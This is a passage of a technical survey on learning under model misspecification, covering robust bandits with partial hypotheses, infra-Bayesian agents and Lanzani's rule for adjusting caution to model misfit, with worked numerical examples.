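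Let Δ be the probability that the closest policy in the class departs from the expert's at least once in an episode, in whichever environment this is more likely. With enough data, the learner's rate of stopping in the training environment and its regret before stopping in the new environment, as a share of the largest possible cost, are both of order √Δ. This is useful only if Δ is very small. If the closest policy departs from the expert's in 0.1% of steps, Δ is about 0.1 for episodes of 100 steps, and √Δ is about 0.3.

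Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method with 30 demonstrations per environment, using trained policies instead of human experts. They ran each test eight times, with 100 episodes in each environment. The table shows how much of the gap the method closed between the expert and a learner that never hands over control.

| Task | Change in the new environment | Gap closed | Handovers in the training environment |
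|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

The results depended on whether the validators could disagree with the base policy. On BipedalWalker, validators trained to disagree in the new environment closed 51% of the gap, while near-copies of the base policy closed 16%. In one Freeway setting, where the expert took the same action in every training state, the near-copies never triggered a handover. The same silent failure occurred in the doctor's example, which used a list of hypotheses instead of trained policies.

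The method limits handovers only in the training environment, so a large change to that environment may lead to a handover in nearly every episode. It also assumes that an expert can take over immediately and at no cost. Handing over too late doesn't help, and in Space Invaders with a different version of the expert, it led to worse results than never handing over.

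## Hypotheses that describe the environment only in part

A learner without a mentor can still avoid depending on a false model by using hypotheses that describe only some features of the environment. Such a hypothesis can be true even when the whole environment is too complex to model. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) develops a theory of bandit problems with these partial hypotheses. Later papers call these problems robust bandits.

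In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's drug doses every month. Studies show how the doses affect symptom A, apart from one unknown number that varies between patients. They also show how likely symptom C is when A and B are present or absent. Symptom B is poorly understood and may depend on the patient's history in complicated ways. An ordinary hypothesis would have to assign B a probability, and that number would likely be wrong. A partial hypothesis gives the probabilities for A and C and allows B to behave in any way.

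### The worst-case benchmark

The learner knows the available actions, the reward function r and a class of hypotheses, one of which, h*, is true. For every action x, a hypothesis h specifies a credal set h(x), a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The learner picks an action x_t.
2. An adversary picks any distribution in h*(x_t).
3. The learner sees an outcome y_t drawn from that distribution and receives the reward r(x_t, y_t).

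The adversary can take the whole history into account. Kosoy treats it mainly as a metaphor for whatever is hard to model. The sets are convex because an adversary that may use either of two distributions can also choose between them at random.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define the value of an action, the value of a hypothesis and regret as

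v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)],

V_h = max over x of v_h(x),

R_T = T·V_h* − E[r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x_T, y_T)].

V_h is the highest average reward a learner could guarantee if it knew h but not what the adversary would do. Regret is negative when the learner earns more than V_h.

For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner has two hypotheses about the average rewards of three actions:

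| Hypothesis | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | V_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | At least 0.5 | Anything | Anything | 0.5 |
| h₂ | At least 0.5 | At least 0.7 | Anything | 0.7 |

An optimistic learner starts with action 2, because h₂ has the higher value. In a run of 10,000 rounds, it can continue as long as its total reward after n tries is at least 0.7n − 2.63√n. If the total ever falls below this limit, the learner rejects h₂ and takes action 1 from then on. If h₂ is true, the chance of this happening is at most 1%.

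If action 2 gives a reward of only 0.2, the test fails after about 28 tries, by which point the learner has lost about 8 relative to the 0.5 per round that h₁ guarantees. No adversary can raise this loss above about 9, because after 173 tries the test requires an average reward of more than 0.5.

If action 2 yields a reward of 0.6, the learner rejects h₂ after about 700 tries and returns to action 1, which may yield only 0.5. It has then given up a better action, but its regret is not positive, because h₁ is the only true hypothesis in this case and h₁ has a value of 0.5.

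Now suppose that h₂ is true, action 2 gives a reward of exactly 0.7 and action 3 always gives 0.9. Both hypotheses allow a reward of 0 from action 3, so its worst-case value is 0 and the learner never tries it. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner receives 2,000 less reward than it would have from action 3, yet its regret is zero.

The regret would include this loss if the class also contained a hypothesis under which action 3 gives a reward of at least 0.9. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that a learner with low regret for every hypothesis in the class gets nearly as much reward as the highest V_h among the true hypotheses.

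### The √T bound and its geometry

When there are infinitely many actions, the learner can't test them one by one, so its hypotheses have to relate the outcomes of different actions. Kosoy assumes that a hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of each action, using linear equations with unknown parameters. These equations can leave much of the outcome undetermined. In a simplified example about traffic lights, the average numbers of trips to the beach and to the cinema add up to a constant, but the split between the two can change from day to day.

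Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a confidence set of parameters and finds the hypothesis in it with the highest value. It repeats that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the confidence set substantially. It then discards the parameters that don't fit and starts again. Ignoring logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with T, its regret is of order

(R/S)·D_Z²·D_W^(5/6)·√T,

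where D_Z is the number of dimensions of the parameter space and D_W is the number of equations.

R and S describe the geometry of the class. R acts like a condition number, which measures how much a calculation can amplify errors. S measures how squarely the solutions of the equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the average outcome is a point (u, v) in a disc of radius 1, the reward is v, and the hypothesis fixes u. The guaranteed reward is then the lowest possible v. At u = 0 it is −1, and an error of 0.01 in u hardly changes it. At u = 1 it is 0, but at u = 0.99 it is already −0.14, so a small error in u matters much more near the edge of the disc. S is 1 at u = 0 and 0.14 at u = 0.99, and it approaches 0 at the edge. Kosoy's earlier thesis, also titled *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), gives lower bounds showing that the regret has to depend on both R and S.

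For the patient with three symptoms, Kosoy calculates that D_Z is 10, D_W is 5, S is 1 and R is at most 12. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the main term of the bound exceeds the largest possible loss for the first 21 million months, even without constants and logarithms. The theorem shows that this kind of learning is possible at a rate of √T, but its bound is not useful for a single patient.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

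A more general theory asks whether a learner can always either earn a good reward or learn something from failing to. For ordinary hypotheses, which assign one distribution to each action, Dylan Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced the decision-estimation coefficient for this purpose in 2021. In one later version, the learner has a current estimate ĥ and picks actions with probabilities p. The coefficient is

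dec_ε(ĥ) = min over p of max over h of [V_h − E_p v_h(x)],

where h ranges over the hypotheses that the learner could hardly distinguish from ĥ by acting in this way, meaning that E_p D²(ĥ(x), h(x)) ≤ ε². D is the Hellinger distance between two distributions. For outcome probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, D² = 1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ).

Suppose drug A cures half of all patients. The doctor estimates that drug B cures 40%, but under another hypothesis it cures 60%. If she gives everyone drug A, she can't tell the two hypotheses apart, and she loses 0.1 recoveries per patient if B is better. The squared distance between the two predictions for B is about 0.02, so for ε = 0.02, giving B to 2% of patients is enough to distinguish the hypotheses. This loses only 0.002 recoveries per patient if B is worse, so the coefficient is about 0.002 instead of 0.1.

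Appel and Kosoy make three changes to cover partial hypotheses. First, they replace the distance with an asymmetric one that is zero if the estimate is in the hypothesis's credal set, so an estimate of 0.8 is at distance zero from "at least 0.5". Second, they subtract the reward that the estimate predicts instead of the worst-case reward, since the adversary may not choose the worst case. Third, they soften the cutoff, so that a hypothesis at twice the allowed squared distance gets half weight instead of being excluded.

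Their algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, picks the probabilities p that minimise this coefficient in each round. Its regret is at most

2T·dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T),

where dec_ε is now the largest coefficient for any estimate and δ is the error probability. β limits the total squared distance between the estimates and the true hypothesis, and α limits how much the estimates overstate the reward in total. With ordinary hypotheses, accurate estimates can't overstate the reward by much. With partial ones they can. If the true hypothesis is "at least 0.7" and an action pays 0.8, a learner that keeps predicting 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too optimistic.

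Appel and Kosoy control both quantities with an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis corresponds to a bettor who profits when that hypothesis is true and the market's prediction lies outside the hypothesis's credal set. A pessimistic bettor profits when the market overstates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can win more than this total, so neither kind of error can continue for long. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the total squared distance is at most about 12 for any number of rounds.

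If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and good enough estimation is possible, regret is of order T^q for some q below 1. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve regret of this order. The bounds can be loose. When the coefficient shrinks like √ε, for example, the upper bound on regret is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound is of order T^(1/2).

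For linear robust bandits, the theory reduces the bound's dependence on the parameter dimension from D_Z² to D_Z. For the patient, the main term becomes informative after about 290,000 months instead of 21 million. The theory also covers environments with states that reset after each episode, where a hypothesis assigns a credal set to the next state and reward. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, regret after T episodes is of order H·√(S³AT), while an earlier method by Tian and colleagues had regret of order T^(2/3). However, with 20 states, four actions and ten steps, the new bound is lower only after about five billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms and putting rewards on the same scale. Neither new bound comes with an efficient algorithm.

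### A polynomial-time learner

In an online discussion of the thesis, *linear infra bayesian bandits*, Kosoy suggested that the linear case lacked an efficient algorithm probably only because nobody had got around to finding one. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak presented an algorithm for a special case in which the actions x and the outcomes y each form a ball. Each hypothesis is a set of equations Cy + Bx + d = 0 that the average outcome must satisfy, and the reward is linear in x and y. The algorithm has regret of order √T and runs in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem.

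A simpler version with regret of order T^(2/3) contains the main idea. It treats an action and its average outcome as a single vector (1, x, y). The vectors that satisfy the true equations form a flat subspace, and the learner approximates this subspace with an ellipsoid that starts out tiny:

1. The learner divides the run into blocks of n rounds and takes the same action throughout each block.
2. For every action, it considers the average outcomes whose vectors lie inside the ellipsoid. If some action has none, it takes that action.
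3. Otherwise, it takes the action whose worst such outcome gives the highest reward.
4. At the end of the block, it averages the observed outcomes. If the resulting vector lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

The ellipsoid contains only vectors that nearly satisfy the true equations, to within about 1/√n. The learner may overlook some possible outcomes, so its estimates of the guaranteed rewards are optimistic. When a block doesn't enlarge the ellipsoid, its average outcome was among those the learner had considered. The learner therefore earned at least the guaranteed reward it had calculated, which is at most about 1/√n below V_h* per round. A block that does enlarge the ellipsoid can lose up to order n, but there are only about log n of these, because each one increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor. In total, regret is of order

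n·log n + T/√n,

and n = T^(2/3) balances the two terms apart from the logarithm. The learner may never identify the whole subspace, but it doesn't need to learn about outcomes that the adversary never uses.

For a million rounds, n is 10,000, so the run has 100 blocks. With two-dimensional actions and outcomes, the proof allows up to 153 blocks that enlarge the ellipsoid, so it guarantees nothing at this scale.

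The √T version replaces the hard boundary of the ellipsoid with a penalty that grows with distance, and updates as soon as the average outcome has deviated enough, rather than at the end of a block. A surprising action then loses about √T instead of T^(2/3) before the learner reacts. The language model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement while working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

The hardest step to compute is the choice of action, which requires finding the action with the largest minimum reward over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak convert the minimum over outcomes into a maximum, which gives a quadratic optimisation problem whose number of constraints stays fixed as the dimensions grow. A known algorithm can solve such problems to any required precision in polynomial time.

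Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in general unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, if the actions form a general polytope, or if the equations contain products of three quantities instead of two. In each case, finding the action with the best guarantee is NP-hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class for which finding that action is easy but learning is still hard.

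The simplex is an important exception because it represents the probabilities of finitely many outcomes, such as the eight combinations of three symptoms. Kosoy's suggestion was therefore right for balls, but the difficulty does arise for general linear classes.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Robust bandits grew out of infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory that Kosoy and Appel set out in 2020. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over some uncertainties, as a Bayesian does, and assumes the worst about those to which it has no basis for assigning probabilities. Its belief is a set of evaluators, each assigning a plan the value λ·E[f] + b, where f is the plan's return, λ is a weight and b is an offset. The agent judges each plan by the lowest of these values. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent adds their value to b instead of dropping it, so that it still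 prefers the plan it judged best beforehand.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). It behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four ordinary two-armed bandits where it had no worst-case uncertainty. They then tested it on three other problems.

In one experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the reward probability could vary in each round between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always took arm 2, which guaranteed it an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Some Bayesian agents took arm 1 and risked an expected reward of only 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues had made those agents completely certain of one extreme case, and they note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have taken arm 2. The infra-Bayesian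 agent doesn't learn here either. If the reward probability is always 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, it still takes arm 2 and earns an average of 0.3 less per round than it could.

Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains $1. The closed box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and is otherwise empty. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the closed box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, and both boxes when the predictor was less accurate. This is the best policy because, at accuracy q, taking the closed box alone yields 10q dollars on average and taking both yields 11 − 10q. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the test shows that it can plan for an environment that responds to its policy, but not that it can learn such an environment.

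The trap bandit is the most informative test. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, the arm that pays 1 more often also has a small chance of paying −1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst case. Regret is relative to the best policy given knowledge of the true world.

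| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 125 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950 |
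| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

By assuming the worst, the infra-Bayesian agent protected itself as well as an agent with a correct prior did, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But in a safe world its median regret was 39.6. Each wrong choice there loses 0.4, so it took the worse arm a median of 99 times. It never became less cautious, unlike robust controllers that adjust their caution to the data.

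Every agent's hypotheses included the true world, so the experiment also tests a wrong prior rather than a wrong hypothesis class. The agent can handle only small problems without states, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Is the weaker benchmark worth it?

Kosoy describes the worst-case benchmark as a concession made in exchange for weaker assumptions. The usual alternative is to measure regret against the best policy in a class, which does not require any hypothesis to be true. Kosoy and Pathak argue that guarantees of this kind are hard to obtain beyond supervised learning. In a bandit without contexts, where each policy is a single action, regret grows as the square root of the number of actions. A bound of that size is of little use with millions of actions, and with infinitely many, regret cannot be bounded without further structure. For environments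 with states, Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. That result does not apply to the worst-case benchmark.

It also remains meaningful when the environment reacts to the learner, as in the rigged casino, because V_h depends only on what the hypothesis guarantees.

Partial hypotheses are also useful when the environment includes other learners. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may not belong to it. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's may have to be outside it, which would make Alice's assumption false. A partial hypothesis can describe the rules of the game without specifying Bob's choices, so it can be true however Bob plays.

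A hypothesis that allows any reward for any action is always true. Its value is the lowest possible reward, so every learner has zero regret under it. The benchmark is therefore only as strong as the true hypotheses in the class, and someone has to supply ones that are also informative.

The guarantee also disappears if every hypothesis is false, even slightly. In the earlier example, suppose action 1 pays 0.3 instead of at least 0.5, and action 2 pays 0.6 instead of at least 0.7. The learner rejects h₂ after about 700 tries, switches to action 1, and from then on earns 0.3 less per round than action 2 would pay. It could detect that h₁ is false too, but the theory doesn't specify what it should do next.

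A user can make a false hypothesis true by widening it, for example from "at least 0.7" to "at least 0.6". This change lowers the benchmark by 0.1, but widening works well when there are only a few actions. In linear problems, widening turns equations into inequalities, and the √T results don't cover inequalities. Kosoy reports that even simple classes of inequalities on the average reward often have poor regret bounds.

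Widening a linear hypothesis until it is true doesn't remove the losses from extrapolation that a misspecified linear model causes. A search problem used by Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz to study such models shows this. Suppose a hypothesis requires every action's average reward to be within 0.01 of a linear function of 1,000 features. Their construction then allows 10,000 actions, of which one gives a reward of about 0.037 and the rest give none. The hypothesis is true and guarantees a reward of about 0.027 from the good action, but the learner still needs about 5,000 tries on average to find that action.

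## Increasing caution as the models fail to fit

Some learners, such as those that use credal sets, assume the worst about whatever their hypotheses leave open, so someone must decide in advance how much the hypotheses should leave open. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) instead describes an agent that acts more cautiously the less well its models explain its past observations. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs over a set of ordinary probabilistic models, but it fears that all of them are wrong.

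### The criterion and the caution rule

For each action a, a model q gives a probability distribution q_a over outcomes y, and u(a, y) is the payoff. A Bayesian with beliefs μ over the models would average the expected payoffs that they predict. Lanzani's agent uses the average robust control criterion:

V(a) = Σ_q μ(q) · min over p of [ E_p u(a, y) + KL(p‖q_a)/λ ].

The relative entropy KL(p‖q) is the average of ln(p(y)/q(y)) when y is drawn from p, and it measures how badly q fits such data. An imagined adversary may replace each model's prediction with any distribution p, but incurs a penalty that grows as p moves away from the prediction. The number λ sets the agent's caution. When λ is close to zero, the penalty is large enough to deter changes, and the agent acts like a Bayesian. When λ is very large, there is almost no penalty, and the agent prepares for the worst outcome that is possible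 under its models.

Caution after t rounds follows the rule

λ_t = LLR_t/(c·t),

where c is a positive constant. LLR_t is a log-likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the past observations are under the best distribution of any kind with how probable they are under the best of the agent's models. If a coin has landed heads 60 times in 100 tosses and the closest model gives heads a probability of 0.4, LLR is about 8.1, or 0.081 per toss. If one of the models is correct, LLR for a coin stays around 0.5 in total, so λ shrinks towards zero as t grows.

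### A bet on a coin

In Lanzani's example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. In each round the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one pays −1, and staying out pays 0. The agent has two models, one that gives heads a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.4, and starts with equal belief in both.

The model with 0.4 fits better, because KL(0.6‖0.4) is 0.08 and KL(0.6‖0.9) is 0.31. The odds in its favour typically grow by a factor of 1.26 (e^0.23) per round, reaching about 100 to 1 after 20 rounds. A Bayesian then bets on tails, expecting to win 0.2 per round, but loses an average of 0.2 per round indefinitely.

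For the cautious agent, the minimum in the criterion has a closed form, −(1/λ)·ln E_q[exp(−λu)]. Once the agent believes in the 0.4 model, a bet on tails is therefore worse than staying out when

0.6·e^(−λ) + 0.4·e^λ > 1.

With x = e^λ, this becomes 0.4·(x − 1)·(x − 1.5) > 0. Since λ is positive, x is greater than 1, so the condition is x > 1.5, or λ > ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. A bet on heads is never attractive under this model. In the long run, the average log-likelihood ratio is

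KL(0.6‖0.4) = 0.6·ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.2·ln 1.5.

Caution λ therefore settles at 0.2·ln 1.5/c, which exceeds ln 1.5 if c is below 0.2. With c = 0.1, λ is about 0.81, so the agent values the bet on tails at −0.19 and declines to bet.

A fixed level of caution could not do this reliably. Robust control, as Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced it to macroeconomics, keeps λ constant. An agent with a fixed λ above 0.405 would avoid the losing bet, but it would also stay out if the 0.4 model were correct and betting on tails earned 0.2 per round. The agent believes in the same model in both cases, which differ only in how well that model fits the data.

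### What the constant c controls

The two formulas imply a limit on the agent's losses. The adversary can always choose the true distribution, and if the agent has settled on an action, the penalty for this choice is the misfit divided by λ, which the caution rule sets to exactly c. The agent therefore never values its settled action at more than c above what the action really earns. If it prefers that action to one with a guaranteed payoff, it earns at least the guaranteed payoff minus c.

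A small c protects the agent better but makes it give up good bets when its model is only slightly wrong. The table shows results for different true probabilities of heads when the agent believes in the 0.4 model.

| True probability of heads | Average payoff of betting on tails | Misfit per round | Agent stays out if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
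| 0.50 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.046 | 0.11 |
| 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.081 | 0.20 |

With c = 0.1, the agent bets when the true probability is 0.45 and stays out when it is 0.55. Between 0.5 and about 0.54, it still bets and loses up to 0.08 per round. With c = 0.01, it would avoid nearly all of these losses but would also give up a profit of 0.10 per round at 0.45.

### Safety and consistency

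Lanzani sets two aims for the long run, each with a tolerance ε:

- A rule for λ is ε-safe if the agent's average payoff is at least the best payoff that any action guarantees, minus ε, whatever the true distribution.
- It is ε-consistent if the agent earns within ε of the truly best action whenever some model is close enough to the truth for every action.

The Bayesian in the coin example is not safe, because it earns −0.2 when it could guarantee 0. An agent that always prepares for the worst is safe but not consistent.

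Lanzani proves that for every ε and every problem that meets certain conditions, some c makes the caution rule both safe and consistent. In some problems, including the coin example, no rule achieves both aims if its λ grows much faster or much slower than the average log-likelihood ratio. In that example, a lenient rule lets λ shrink to zero even though the models keep failing to fit, so the agent eventually bets on tails and loses 0.2 per round.

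A demanding rule, such as λ = LLR/√t, fails when a model is almost right. If the true probability of heads is 0.91 and the best model's is 0.9, betting on heads earns 0.82 per round on average. But the misfit keeps adding up, and after about 15 million rounds the agent stops betting for good. This is a failure in the limit, so a demanding rule might still work well over fewer rounds.

The proposition lets c depend on the problem and gives no single value that works for every problem. One reason is that c has the same units as the payoff. If the coin bet paid 100 instead of 1, c would only have to be below 20 for the agent to stay out.

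The proposition also requires that one model fit best whichever action the agent takes, and that models that nearly agree about one action nearly agree about the others. The distribution of outcomes must stay fixed and depend only on the current action. Suppose instead that the coin lands heads with probability 0.4 for 10,000 rounds and 0.6 afterwards. With c = 0.1, the agent keeps betting on tails for about 24,000 more rounds and loses about 4,800, because the long period of good fit keeps the average low.

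### Why bandit problems are excluded

In the coin example, the agent has full information because it sees how the coin lands even in rounds when the agent stays out. In a typical bandit problem, several models can fit the data from one action equally well but predict different results for another, which violates the first condition.

Lanzani gives an example with two actions. The first always pays 0 and reveals nothing. The second costs 0.1 and then pays 1 or −1. One model gives the payoff of 1 a probability of 0.9, and the other gives it a probability of 0.1. If the agent considers both models equally likely, the second action has an expected payoff of −0.1, and caution makes it look worse. The agent never tries it, even if the first model is correct and the action would earn 0.7 per round. Both models fit the agent's data perfectly throughout, because it only ever sees the first action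 pay 0.

The agent fails because it considers only the current round, so it sees no value in experimenting. A Bayesian that ignores the future would fail in the same way. Lanzani reports that in an extension of the theory, the same caution rule is consistent in bandit problems if the agent is patient enough.

### Where learning leads

The theory of Bayesian agents with wrong models provides the benchmark for long-run behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, survey this theory, which mostly concerns agents that never doubt their set of models. Its central concept is the Berk–Nash equilibrium, which they introduced in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (2016). A single agent's action is such an equilibrium if some belief satisfies two conditions:

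1. The action is optimal given the belief.
2. The belief gives weight only to the models that best fit the data which that action produces, as measured by relative entropy.

The second condition follows from Bayes' rule, under which the odds against a worse-fitting model grow exponentially at a rate equal to the difference in relative entropy, as in the coin example. So if the agent's actions converge, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But an equilibrium need not be a limit of the agent's actions. With finitely many actions and outcomes, agents who start with nearby beliefs reliably converge to an equilibrium only if its action is the unique best choice under every belief over the best-fitting models.

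Lanzani shows how caution changes the outcome when the agent settles on an action whose results no model fits exactly:

| Agent | Long-run caution | Action it can settle on |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Shrinks to zero | A Berk–Nash equilibrium |
| Balanced, using the rule above | The remaining misfit divided by c | The best robust choice given the best-fitting models |
| Demanding | Grows without limit | The best choice for the worst outcome the models allow |

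Lanzani links the demanding agent to people who expect small samples to closely match the true probabilities and therefore treat ordinary early deviations as serious failures.

An agent may also never settle on one action. In an example from the survey by Esponda and Pouzo, a seller sells an average of 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10. The seller believes that demand is a straight line, but none of the lines it considers is steep enough to fit both points. While the seller charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the higher price, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68. The seller therefore raises its price to 10, sells only 2 units, and eventually returns to 2. In the long run, it charges 10 in one round out of 36, which reduces its average revenue by about 1.3 compared with always charging 2. This resembles the oscillation from skewed data in bandit algorithms,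 because the seller's actions keep changing which line fits best.

### Cycles of caution

A balanced agent can cycle even when its beliefs no longer change, because its caution depends on its actions. Suppose the agent in the coin example saw the coin only when it bet. While it is not betting, nothing contradicts its models, so the average misfit falls and λ falls with it. Once λ drops below ln 1.5, the agent bets on tails again, the models fit poorly again, and λ rises.

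In the long run, the share s of rounds in which it bets must keep λ at the point of indifference:

s·0.2·ln 1.5/c = ln 1.5, so s = 5c.

With c = 0.1, the agent bets in half of all rounds and loses an average of 0.1 per round over the whole run. This loss is still within the limit of c, but the agent never learns to stop betting permanently.

Lanzani uses this mechanism to explain cycles in monetary policy. A central bank chooses between a conservative policy and an aggressive one that accepts higher inflation to reduce unemployment. Its models describe the conservative policy correctly but leave out the extra inflation volatility that the aggressive policy causes. The models fit well under the conservative policy, so the bank becomes less cautious until the aggressive policy looks better. The unexpected volatility then makes the bank cautious again. If c is small enough, neither policy can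 last. Lanzani proves that a long-run mixture of the two exists, and that the bank uses the aggressive policy more when the trade-off between inflation and unemployment is more favourable.

The agent has little reason to break such a cycle. When a single model fits best overall, the agent converges towards indifference among the actions in the cycle, so it expects almost no gain from committing to one. But that expectation comes from the agent's own models, and under the true payoffs, staying out of the coin bet is clearly better.

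### When caution does not help

Caution favours actions whose payoffs are less exposed to uncertainty, and this may or may not correct the agent's mistake. Lanzani considers people who treat a progressive income tax as a flat rate and therefore work too much. Caution reduces this error because working less reduces their exposure to a tax bill they can't explain. This is consistent with a survey Lanzani cites, in which about 40% of people had beliefs that matched the flat-rate simplification but 20% fewer acted on it.

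A buyer who overlooks that higher bids attract better goods makes the opposite mistake and bids too low. Bidding zero has a certain payoff, so caution makes the buyer even less willing to bid above zero and, in some cases, stops trade altogether.

Caution has no effect if a wrong model perfectly fits the data that the agent's own action produces. Esponda and Pouzo's survey gives the example of a worker who overestimates their own ability. Suppose output averages 1 + a, where a is effort, and the worker's payoff is output minus a²/2, so the best effort is 1. The worker believes that output averages (2 + a)·θ and learns θ from experience. At an effort of 0.618, output averages 1.618, which the worker's model fits exactly with θ = 0.618. The best effort under that value of θ is also 0.618.

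The worker therefore puts in too little effort and loses about 0.07 per round. The log-likelihood ratio per round goes to zero, so λ also goes to zero, and Lanzani's agent behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian.

An agent could compare its model with rivals instead of becoming more cautious, but this doesn't always remove a wrong model. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba) shows that a wrong model can persist against many competitors, including the correct one, even with unlimited data. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani) studies populations in which models spread when they lead to actions with higher payoffs. There, a wrong model can survive a rival that fits the data better but leads to lower payoffs.
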